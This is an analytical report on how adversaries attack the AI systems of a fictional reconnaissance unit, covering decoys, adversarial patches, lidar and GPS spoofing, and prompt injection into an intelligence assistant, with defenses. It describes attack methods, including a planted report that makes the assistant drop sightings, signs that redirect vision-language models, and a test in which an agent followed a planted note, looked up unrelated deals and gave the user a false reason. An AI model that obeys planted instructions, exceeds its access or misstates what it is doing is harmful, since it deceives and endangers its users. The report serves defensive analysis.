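Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the original results were cherry-picked. But they tested only a few small models, and their conclusion doesn't cover decoys meant to cause false detections, which they left for future work. They do warn that many false detections could occupy human reviewers until the reviewers start ignoring the system.

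Eykholt and colleagues object more broadly that researchers tend to assume the attacker already has unlimited access to the model, and so skip the steps at which a defender could have stopped the attack. One published attack, for example, lets a hospital employee hide improper access to a patient's record from detection software by disguising the request with a series of others. When the attacker knew the entire access log, all of the disguising requests escaped detection, but with partial knowledge only 25% did.

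Even the partial knowledge was unrealistic, because the attacker would have to see about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140. Someone with access to the rest would probably be on the IT staff, who could bypass the detection software entirely.

This argument applies well to the reconnaissance unit's server but less well to its drones, which the enemy can observe without leaving a record and may recover after a crash. In RAND's first experiment, an attacker who found the model's weights in a crashed drone would move from the bottom row of the table to the top.

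Researchers have good reason to assume such powerful attackers, because many published defenses failed as soon as someone attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. Defenders should still test their defenses against such attackers, but should not use that assumption to estimate how often an attack will occur.

Newer attacks have weakened parts of RAND's case. The study cites a 2021 method, FAKEBOB, which requires an attacker only to query a speaker-recognition system. It succeeded in 70 to 100% of tests over the air, although such tests typically put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. Researchers have also used a patterned umbrella to mislead drones that follow a person, at a range where the camera sees the pattern clearly. These results make close-range attacks more credible, but they don't overcome the distance problem that made the patches fail in the desert.

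### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars offer better evidence about what adversaries choose to do, but much weaker evidence about whether it works. In the best-known case, Russia put tires on its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reproduces a satellite image from August 28, 2023, that shows a Tu-95 at the Engels-2 air base with tires on its wings and fuselage. A year later, DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, described up to 20 tires on each wing of bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

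The images show that Russian crews covered their aircraft with tires, but the reason has to be inferred. The War Zone argued that the tires would confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of a target. The timing fits this explanation, because Ukraine had recently acquired Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared seekers of this kind. Other observers thought the tires might give some physical protection against drones.

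According to the article's headline, the US military has confirmed that the tires were meant to confuse missile seekers. The transcript in *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports a narrower claim. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used tires on an aircraft's wings as an example of why users should be able to retrain models. With the tires there, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." She did not mention Russia in that passage or give test results. Her remark makes it plausible that the trick can work, but it is not evidence of what Russia intended or that the tires made any missile miss. It also may not apply to missiles, because their image matching may not use a trained neural network.

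Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases, including Olenya, on June 1, 2025 is weak evidence about whether the tires confuse targeting software, because people flew the drones remotely over mobile networks. AI may have helped with aiming, but there is no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* counts 117 drones launched and more than 40 aircraft struck, but doesn't mention tires. At most, the raid suggests that measures meant to confuse software offer little protection against a human pilot with a clear view.

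Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and a submarine silhouette at a naval base. The War Zone had earlier noticed that new paint blacked out large parts of the hulls of Black Sea Fleet warships, and judged it very likely meant to confuse Storm Shadow missiles. Here too, analysts inferred the purpose from photographs of the paint.

There is some evidence from the Russian side of what the stripes on the trucks are for. A Russian military blogger's caption on a photograph from May 31, 2026 described them as an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. The account comes from a blogger rather than the soldiers who chose the paint, but it agrees with what outside experts say. Nobody has published figures on whether striped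 trucks survive longer.

The effect would also depend on which tasks the software handles and which the operator handles. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes Ukrainian drone strikes. An operator who sees a striped truck will recognize it easily. But an operator who watches several drones and looks mainly at objects the AI has flagged may never notice a truck that the AI misses.

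A less strict detector is more likely to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses should not generalize to school buses. Paint that pushes the other side to accept looser matches could therefore put civilian vehicles at greater risk, even if that side soon learns to recognize the stripes.

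Today's observers of the Russian trucks have photographs from social media, but even careful records might not settle whether the paint works. British ships had similar "dazzle" patterns in the First World War, and Fast Company cites a 1918 Admiralty analysis of records for a whole fleet. Submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and unpainted ones on 1.12%, which suggests that the paint did harm. Yet among ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones.

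How long a disguise keeps working depends largely on how quickly the defender adapts. Moore described models that developers update only twice a year. Her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine need weekly changes because Russian tactics change every week. The reconnaissance unit retrains weekly, but that helps only after someone notices the missed trucks and labels enough pictures of them.

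In the war with Iran, both sides used deception, but no public account shows that it fooled an AI system. An Israeli defense official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that US warplanes parked in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israeli jets prepared to take off from a base in the north. Iran may have been watching through Chinese satellite images. A detector that correctly identified every parked aircraft could still have helped lead its users to the wrong conclusion.

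*Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck* relays an April 2026 New York Times report that the United States could not be sure how many launchers it had destroyed, because Iran had deployed decoys. US forces used the Maven system in the war, so AI software may have processed data on some of the decoys. It is unknown whether the software, the analysts or both mistook them for launchers.

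Other stories from the war deserve less trust. On March 4, 2026, the Israeli military published infrared video of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that some viewers thought the target was only paint on the ground, while others took the smoke's movement as a sign of a real aircraft. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation that the target was a decoy, and established that a widely shared picture of painted aircraft was AI-generated. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* also found no evidence that Iran had confirmed using painted decoys.

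Good decoys may also become more expensive. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, according to The War Zone. In his view, a decoy must imitate the aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it, which might mean adding a heat source, tire tracks and people coming and going. A much simpler decoy would probably fool the reconnaissance unit, which has only ordinary cameras and a detector.

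### Ranking the attacks on the reconnaissance unit

The following ranking orders attacks from most to least likely against this fictional unit. It is a judgment based on what armies have done and on the resources each attack requires.

| Attack | What the enemy must know | What it must build and place | How long it has to work | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or false satellite positions | Which signals the drones use | A transmitter within range | While a drone is nearby | None needed |
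| Decoy weapons | Which targets the unit looks for | Dummies in plain view | Until an analyst recognizes them | Parking real but unimportant vehicles in view |
| Unfamiliar paint or covers | What the vehicles normally look like | Paint, tires or tarpaulins | Until the unit retrains its detector | A net or barn, if the vehicle can stay still |
| Instructions hidden in a report | How reports reach headquarters | A message that the assistant will read | Until the assistant writes its summary | An ordinary false report |
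| Scenes staged for the retraining footage | Which footage the unit keeps | Many similar scenes | Through at least one retraining cycle | Decoys, which work the same day |
| Computed patch on a vehicle | The detector, or enough to train a substitute | A pattern large enough for the camera | Throughout a pass, from changing angles | Unfamiliar paint |
| Altered detector file | How the unit approves and delivers updates | Access to the server and a doctored model | Until someone checks the file | Deleting the footage or shutting down the server |

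The enemy's circumstances can change this order. The computed patch becomes more likely if the enemy recovers a drone with readable weights, and the altered file becomes more likely if it has an agent among the labeling contractors. The decision also depends on how much damage each attack would do. A striped truck makes the unit miss one detection at a time, whereas a doctored detector would reach every aircraft at the next update. Checking the file before each update takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if the attack never comes.

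## Protecting the cameras, sensors and navigation of autonomous vehicles

A vision model's error causes physical harm only if it changes how a vehicle moves, and it must pass through several steps first. A detector or tracker marks an object in the sensor data. Other software estimates the object's distance, and the controller uses that estimate to set the vehicle's speed and direction. Once the vehicle has moved, its sensors record the scene from a new position and the cycle repeats.

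*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers to see which errors survive this process in cars, ground robots and drones. Tracking software can strengthen an attack by bridging the frames in which it fails. Prediction software can also strengthen an attack. Modern lidar makes it very hard for an attacker to create a false car less than 5 meters ahead, where it would trigger an emergency stop. But a false car moving at medium range may lead the software to predict a collision, and the vehicle brakes hard anyway. Other steps weaken an attack, as when a second sensor contradicts the first or a stored map already contains the road sign that the camera missed.

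A patch computed for one distance may stop working as the vehicle approaches, and the controller can then recover using correct readings. But if the patch becomes more effective at close range, every movement toward it makes the error larger.

### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person. The user marks the person on a screen, and a model called a tracker finds them in each new video frame and draws a box around them. Most of these drones judge distance by the size of the box, flying forward when it shrinks and backward when it grows.

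Suppose the person is $S$ meters tall and stands $d$ meters away. With a lens of focal length $f$, measured in pixels, the box should be $fS/d$ pixels tall. The drone stores the box's height at the starting distance $d_0$ and tries to maintain it. If an attack shrinks the box to a fraction $k$ of its proper height, the drone stops when

$$k\,\frac{fS}{d} = \frac{fS}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = k\,d_0$$

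A box half as tall as it should be ($k = 1/2$) therefore brings the drone from 12 meters to 6. The drone stops there if $k$ stays at one half, but if the tracker follows a smaller and smaller part of the pattern as the image gets sharper, $k$ keeps falling and the drone keeps approaching.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) produced this effect with a patterned umbrella that the tracked person opens toward the drone. The attack assumes that the drone follows from within about 20 meters, the typical limit for consumer models, and that the attacker has complete knowledge of the drone's tracker, for example by buying the same model and reverse-engineering it. The short range avoids the resolution problem that made RAND's printed patches fail in the desert.

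The team judged success by whether the drone came within three distances: 9 meters (the reach of a net gun), 6 meters (close enough to deceive its cameras with projected light) and half a meter (close enough to hit). When designed with full knowledge of the tracker, the strongest version of the umbrella met all three criteria in every run, against both trackers the team tried it on. A simpler version always brought the drone within 9 meters but never within half a meter. The formula explains the difference, because $k$ stayed almost constant with the simpler pattern but fell as the drone approached the stronger one.

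The 100% result came under conditions that favored the attacker. An operator carried the drone toward the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box regained its original size. The person and the place also appeared in the videos the team used to compute the pattern. The runs started 6 to 12 meters away, so some began within reach of the net gun, and the half-meter result is therefore the most informative.

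The pattern worked much less well on trackers it did not target. On recorded video, the team measured the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, averaged over lenient and strict criteria. The strongest version scored 53.6% against the trackers it targeted but 4.0% against others, while the simpler version scored 13.1% against others. These scores are not comparable with the 100%, because an attack that always halved the distance would score only about 50%.

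The team then flew three commercial drones whose trackers it did not know, ten times each. Only one of the umbrellas worked on them. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 meters away, came within 9 meters in 60% of flights and within 6 meters in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow at about 2 meters, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. The box has to shrink by only a quarter to bring a drone from 12 meters to 9, which may explain why the pattern did so well on the Mini 4 Pro despite its poor transfer scores. These rates are also very uncertain because each drone flew only ten times. For six successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

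Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro performs. They also tried three published defenses, with poor results once they had adapted the umbrella to them:

- One checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian's would. It flagged 61% of the basic attacks but only 3% of the adapted ones.
- Another compares the tracker with a separate detector and with the person's pose. It flagged 52% of the adapted attacks, but also 66% of ordinary umbrellas, so it would be of little use in the rain.
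- The last looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own motion. In a simulated flight it missed the attack at every setting, because the drone approached gradually.

A more direct protection is to measure the distance separately, for instance with a laser rangefinder, and stop the drone from coming closer than a set limit. The limit has to use this measurement, because during the attack the box keeps the height it had at 12 meters.

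### Why attacks on road signs failed on most cars

Attacks that work in the laboratory often do much worse on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods of hiding road signs against four popular car models. In the original papers, patterns computed on one AI model had fooled other models in 51.6% of cases on average. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern failed in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in every run.

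Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern must work at every moment at which the car could recognize the sign, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If there are $n$ independent moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

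Suppose a vehicle checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and each check is independent. An attack that hides a real sign from 80% of checks succeeds in only 11% of approaches, because it has to work every time. A false sign that fools 20% of checks succeeds in 89% of approaches, because it has to work only once. Neighboring frames resemble each other, so the real gap is smaller, but the false sign still succeeds more often. Adding memory to protect against missed signs also makes a single false detection last longer.

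Wang and colleagues consider memory one major reason the attacks failed, but this explanation does not fit the results well. The car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The poor transfer of attacks between models is probably more important. That protection could disappear if an attacker obtained the car's own model, and it doesn't cover language models that read signs and may follow instructions written on them.

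### False lidar returns

Lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses. An attacker beside the road can create a false object by sending pulses that the sensor registers as echoes, or make a real object disappear by disrupting its echoes. Neither attack requires knowledge of the detector.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated both attacks on 195 recorded drives and tested nine detectors. False vehicles fooled the detectors 7 to 54% of the time, and attempts to hide real vehicles succeeded 50 to 100% of the time, depending on the detector and the strength of the attack. Detectors that combine several frames missed fewer real vehicles but accepted more false ones. Against the widest removal attack, the best of them missed the vehicle 50% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic single-frame detector. Against the strongest false vehicle, the same multi-frame detector was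 fooled 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the single-frame detector.

Training may cause part of this weakness. Developers often give a detector more examples by copying vehicles from one lidar recording into another, which is very close to what the attacker does.

One of the nine detectors used a camera as well as lidar. Although the simulation altered only the lidar data, this detector still accepted the strongest false vehicle 37% of the time and missed the real vehicle in up to 100% of cases. This shows that adding a camera is not enough to protect against such attacks, though results from a single detector cannot establish whether combining sensors helps.

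The simulation probably overstates the danger on the road because it counted a removal attack as successful even if the detector found the vehicle but placed its bounding box badly. It also did not examine whether a car would have braked or crashed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list defenses in newer sensors, such as timing checks and coded pulses that let the sensor reject signals from other sources.

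Coded lidar pulses should give little protection against mirrors, because a mirror returns the sensor's own pulse with the correct code. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports experiments in which ordinary flat mirrors created false obstacles or concealed real ones, and caused the driving software Autoware to make hazardous maneuvers. The problem matters for ground vehicles such as DARPA's test vehicle, but not for the reconnaissance unit's drones, which carry no lidar.

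### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. If a jammer drowns out these signals, the receiver usually reports that it has no position, and the vehicle can respond by switching to another method of navigation. A successful spoofer sends stronger imitations of the signals, so the receiver continues to report a position that looks normal, which gives the vehicle no reason to switch.

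GPS interference has become routine near conflicts. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships and made some appear to be at airports or a nuclear power plant (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). On March 7, the number of affected ships was above 1,650 (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). Worldwide, jamming averaged 5,131 incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026 and affected 124,235 vessels (PortNews, *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*). These figures all come from the shipping intelligence firm Windward. The totals depend heavily on who counts and how, and another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and March 3.

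Spoofing has probably also sent armed drones into the wrong country. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). At least four more strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

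BB.lv's *Эксперты объяснили, как Россия перенаправляет украинские дроны в сторону стран Балтии* (2026) relays what navigation experts told The Telegraph about how Russia diverts Ukrainian drones toward the Baltic states. A powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad first jams the drone's receiver, which then searches for a new signal and locks onto a stronger false one. The false signal makes the drone appear to be deeper inside Russia than it is. The autopilot turns west to get back on course, and the drone crosses the border.

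Ukrainian officials say Russia deliberately diverts the drones toward its neighbors, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. But Military Times found it unclear whether the diversions were deliberate or a side effect of defending the ports, and noted that small navigation errors can grow on flights of up to 1,000 kilometers.

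The strays are also a tiny share of the drones launched. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, citing The Times, reports that interference may have diverted about ten or more drones since March. The Finnish military counted about 2,500 drones in one week of March, according to Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. Even so, the dispute over one drone that crashed near a Latvian oil depot in May brought down the prime minister.

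Good fallbacks help civil aircraft cope when satellite navigation fails. On November 9, 2026, probable jamming disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that around fifty aircraft were affected, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* gives a higher figure. Seven aircraft approaching Schiphol reported problems, and all landed safely with the help of other systems and air traffic controllers. A small drone behind enemy lines has no controllers or ground-based landing signals to fall back on.

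### What onboard AI guidance solves and what it exposes

A drone that navigates by camera and identifies its target with its own software needs neither satellites nor a radio link. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes how Ukraine sends AI-guided Hornet drones toward areas more than 100 miles away, where they find and track military vehicles themselves. Analysts say the software makes the drones more resistant to electronic warfare.

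The Institute for the Study of War judged promises of an immediate AI drone revolution premature as of June 2025, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet*. The article also lists poor cameras, unreliable software and trouble with moving targets, hills and forests. One soldier said he would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI. Many units preferred drones that trail an optical fiber, which prevents jamming but limits their range. The Hornets' long-range attacks suggest that developers have since overcome some of these problems, at least for vehicles on roads.

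A drone that flies 200 kilometers on its own may develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians, an expert told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*. Onboard guidance also leaves the camera exposed to decoys, paint and patches. The reconnaissance unit should therefore treat visual guidance as a second source of information and keep using satellite positions that pass its checks.

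### Protective choices and their costs

No single measure covers all of these attacks, and each has a price in money, weight, computing time or missed targets.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several types of sensor | An attack on one sensor | Weight, money and calibration; the attacked sensor may still dominate |
| Several image scales | Patterns that work only at one resolution | Slower processing; an attacker can design for several scales |
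| Antennas that suppress interference by direction | Jamming and spoofing | More expensive and larger receivers |
| Inertial navigation | Loss or falsification of satellite signals | Its error grows with time |
| Visual navigation | False positions and inertial drift | Needs recognizable ground, usable light and recent images |
| Limits on maneuvers | Collisions, sudden dives and close approaches | Lost targets, and stops that an attacker can provoke |

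Sensor fusion, which combines several measurements into one estimate, protects a vehicle only if the system detects when the measurements disagree. The usual method gives each measurement a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, where the standard deviation $\sigma$ describes its typical error. Suppose a drone's satellite navigation has a standard deviation of 3 meters and its visual estimate has one of 30 meters. The satellite position gets a weight of 1/9 and the visual estimate 1/900, so 99% of the combined position comes from the satellites. This weighting is sensible in peacetime, but under spoofing the false signal almost entirely determines the result. The system therefore has to compare the two positions before it averages them.

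Checking several image scales means running the detector or tracker on both the full image and a reduced copy. Halving the resolution has roughly the same effect as doubling the distance, so a pattern that needs fine detail may produce different results in the two copies. Running two passes takes longer, and a tracker that falls behind is more likely to lose its target. Xie and colleagues rejected one published defense as too slow for this reason. They also warn that an attacker who has computed a pattern to work under many image changes can defeat defenses that only transform the image. Comparing scales will therefore catch simple patterns more reliably than carefully designed ones.

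Limits on maneuvers should not depend on a value the attacker controls. A rule that forbids a drone to leave Russian airspace is useless if a spoofed receiver places the drone far inside Russia. A rule based on compass heading and flight time would be more robust, because a drone that has flown west for half an hour cannot be farther east than where it started. A minimum height and a maximum descent rate would barely restrict the reconnaissance unit's drones, which only have to take pictures. An attack drone would need much looser limits because it has to fly toward its target.

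### Testing whether a reported position is plausible

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which a computer can predict where the drone should be now. The system compares this prediction with the position the satellite receiver reports. A gap of a few meters is normal, so the test expresses the gap in standard deviations:

$$D^2 = \frac{(\Delta x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(\Delta y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

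The gap is $\Delta x$ meters east and $\Delta y$ meters north, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are its usual standard deviations in those directions. Suppose one of the unit's drones finds a gap of 9 meters east and 6 meters north, with a standard deviation of 3 meters on each axis. Then

$$D^2 = \frac{81}{9} + \frac{36}{9} = 13$$

If the errors on the two axes are independent and follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ stays below 9.21 in 99% of genuine measurements. The value of 13 exceeds this threshold, so the drone should reject the position. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about once in 670 checks. But at one check per second, a 1% false alarm rate means about 36 false alarms an hour, so the drone should not give up satellite navigation altogether after a single failed check.

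The test works well against a sudden jump but can miss a slow drift, because the drone corrects its next prediction with every satellite position it accepts, which pulls the prediction along with the false signal. Suppose that each second the false position moves east by half a meter and the drone corrects its estimate by a tenth of the gap. The gap grows to 5 meters, where a tenth of it equals half a meter, and stays there. $D^2$ is then only 25/9, or about 2.8, far below the threshold. After ten minutes the drone is nearly 300 meters from where its computer places it, and on average the test has not raised many more alarms than usual.

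A second prediction that ignores the satellites would not follow the drift, but its error grows over time. If its standard deviation after 25 minutes is 200 meters on each axis, an offset of 300 meters gives a $D^2$ of only 2.25. The drone needs an independent position fix, for instance from matching the camera image to stored aerial photographs. If the gap between the visual and satellite positions has a standard deviation of 15 meters, the same offset gives a $D^2$ of 400. An alarm that adds up small deviations over time could detect the drift earlier. Over water or fresh snow, the camera image may contain nothing to match, so the unit should plan routes that pass recognizable landmarks before the inertial error becomes too large.

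## Protecting language models that read what an adversary can write

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a language model reads, such as the reports read by the assistant at the reconnaissance unit's headquarters. A drone can check its satellite position against its camera images, but the assistant has no comparable check for planted instructions.

### How a planted report changes the summary

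Suppose 200 reports arrive overnight and the commander wants a one-page summary at six. The software around the model assembles one long text. It starts with the unit's standing instructions, such as listing enemy movements by road, and continues with the commander's request and the reports. The model then writes the summary piece by piece, and everything in that text can influence each piece.

Developers mark where the instructions end and train their models to give the instructions priority. But a model learns this priority from examples, as a detector learns to recognize trucks, and can make the same kinds of mistakes. When a model reads several reports, no fixed rule prevents a sentence in one from changing how the model treats another.

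Report 140 comes from someone posing as a local resident, and most of it describes a broken water pump. In one sentence, the writer asks the assistant to leave out the northern road. If the assistant follows this instruction, its summary omits three genuine sightings of trucks on that road, even though the reports of those sightings are unaltered. The summary is still well written, so the commander has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

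The damage can be greater if the assistant is an agent that can schedule drone flights and send messages. The planted sentence could cause it to move tonight's flight to the south, or send the whole file of reports to an outside address. The attacker does not need to know much about the unit. As Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can work on every agent that summarizes it.

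*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. The unit can vet its own users but not everyone who writes reports, because some of the most useful reports come from strangers.

### False reports that contain no commands

The enemy can also send a false report, for instance that forty trucks are moving south. The assistant includes the claim in its summary, as it should, and so would a model that resists every injection. The unit therefore has to deal with lies the way intelligence staff always have, by asking who the source is and whether anyone else has seen the trucks.

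A lie in one report mostly affects what the summary says about that report's subject, while an injected command can change how the assistant handles the other 199 reports. An analyst can check for an injected command by rerunning the summary without the suspicious report. If the new summary includes other people's sightings that were missing before, the report was probably acting as an instruction.

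Some attacks fall between injected instructions and ordinary false information. For example, a report might falsely claim that a patrol has withdrawn its earlier sighting on the northern road. The report contains no command, but an assistant working correctly would drop the sighting, as would a human clerk. Either would have to ask the patrol to find out that the claim was false.

Pro-Russian websites have planted false material on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, according to a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited by ExecutiveGov. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite domains associated with the network. This shows that planted material reaches the models' answers, but not that a military user acted on it or that a state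 has hidden commands in documents for an assistant to follow.

If twelve websites in a network copy a claim from one author, an assistant's summary may describe the claim as widely reported. The unit's summaries should therefore keep the original source and time of each claim, and analysts should count independent origins instead of documents. Tracing origins takes time, so in a fast operation the unit may have to trace only claims that would change a decision.

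### Printed signs that redirect vehicles

Commands can also reach a model through a camera. A vision-language model processes images together with written instructions, and it can read a sign in the picture. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could mislead such models making decisions for vehicles and drones. The attacker in the study cannot see inside the model, but can query it and knows the vehicle's task and the developers' standing instructions.

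The team tested GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with public weights. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between a safe roof and a dangerous one. In the driving task, a car had to decide what to do in traffic, for example while people were using a crosswalk. In the search task, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian car.

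The researchers then printed signs for a small robotic car. A second vehicle stood in front of the car, so the correct answer was to stop. The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's answer. The researchers had not used any of these images to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
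| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign. In the driving task it did so for a third of the images, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Its lower rates therefore don't show that it is safer. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text, which means a more capable model can be easier to mislead this way.

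The robot results come from photographs taken with the car's camera, and an attack counted as successful if the model answered that the car should proceed, so they do not measure how often a moving car would have crashed. In simulations of complete flights, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign and landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

In one robot test, GPT-4o generated a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. A separate distance sensor that stops the car in front of any obstacle would have helped, because it works regardless of the model's output. Since the model had already identified the danger, better object detection would not have helped.

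The attack still took some effort, because simple signs often failed and the team had to search for wording and colors that worked. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

The reconnaissance unit's drones are safe from such signs for now because their detector cannot read. If the unit replaces it with a vision-language model, the designers can rule out every instruction in the scene, because a military drone takes orders only from its own side. Burbano and colleagues doubt that vehicles on public streets can accept instructions only from known people, since a road worker with a sign may have good reason to direct traffic. The drone's model may still need to read markings on vehicles as evidence.

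### Failures in deployed assistants

In mid-2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an email from outside a company extract the company's data. It required several failures in a row:

1. An outsider could put text in front of Copilot by sending an ordinary email.
2. Copilot treated instructions in the email as part of its task.
3. It had access to sensitive data that the sender was not allowed to see.
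4. It could send that data out automatically, without anyone clicking or approving anything.

Preventing any one of these steps would stop the leak, but the first is hard to prevent because an office needs to receive email. EchoLeak is evidence of a serious weakness in a widely used product, although Chhabra and colleagues describe what such an email could do, not a theft from a particular victim.

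The security company Reco found a similar weakness in a test of a customer-service agent that ran on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. The company planted a fake internal note in a customer record. The agent's instructions told it to treat such records as data and to flag any commands in them, but it followed the note and looked up another company's deals, telling the user that it was checking for a possible conflict. It could do this because it had access to deals unrelated to its task. The test shows that a written prohibition is not enough to prevent such failures, though a single example does not show how often they happen, and Reco sells protection against them.

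Attackers can also tamper with the software that connects an agent to its tools. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious update that made one such connector secretly send an attacker a copy of every email it processed. A filter for incoming text would have missed this attack because it was not an injection. The unit should therefore approve updates to its assistant's connectors as carefully as it approves new versions of its detector.

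### How often injections succeed in late 2026

Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that pays people to attack AI models in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a competition that Gray Swan organized with AI developers and government testing institutes from the United States and Britain. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant.

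Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which Anthropic used in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its public report of the model's test results. The card also includes a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios it would later attack. In December, Gray Swan published newer results for many developers' models in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Claude results below were measured without filters designed specifically against injection.

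| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December results | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December results | 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
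| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer by its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, trained attacker | 200 per scenario | 57% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |

The same model can look almost immune or almost defenseless depending on the test. In the coding test, the attacker had practiced on the exact scenarios. An enemy of the reconnaissance unit could not do that without a copy of the unit's assistant. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive and notes that real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and that they risk detection with each attempt.

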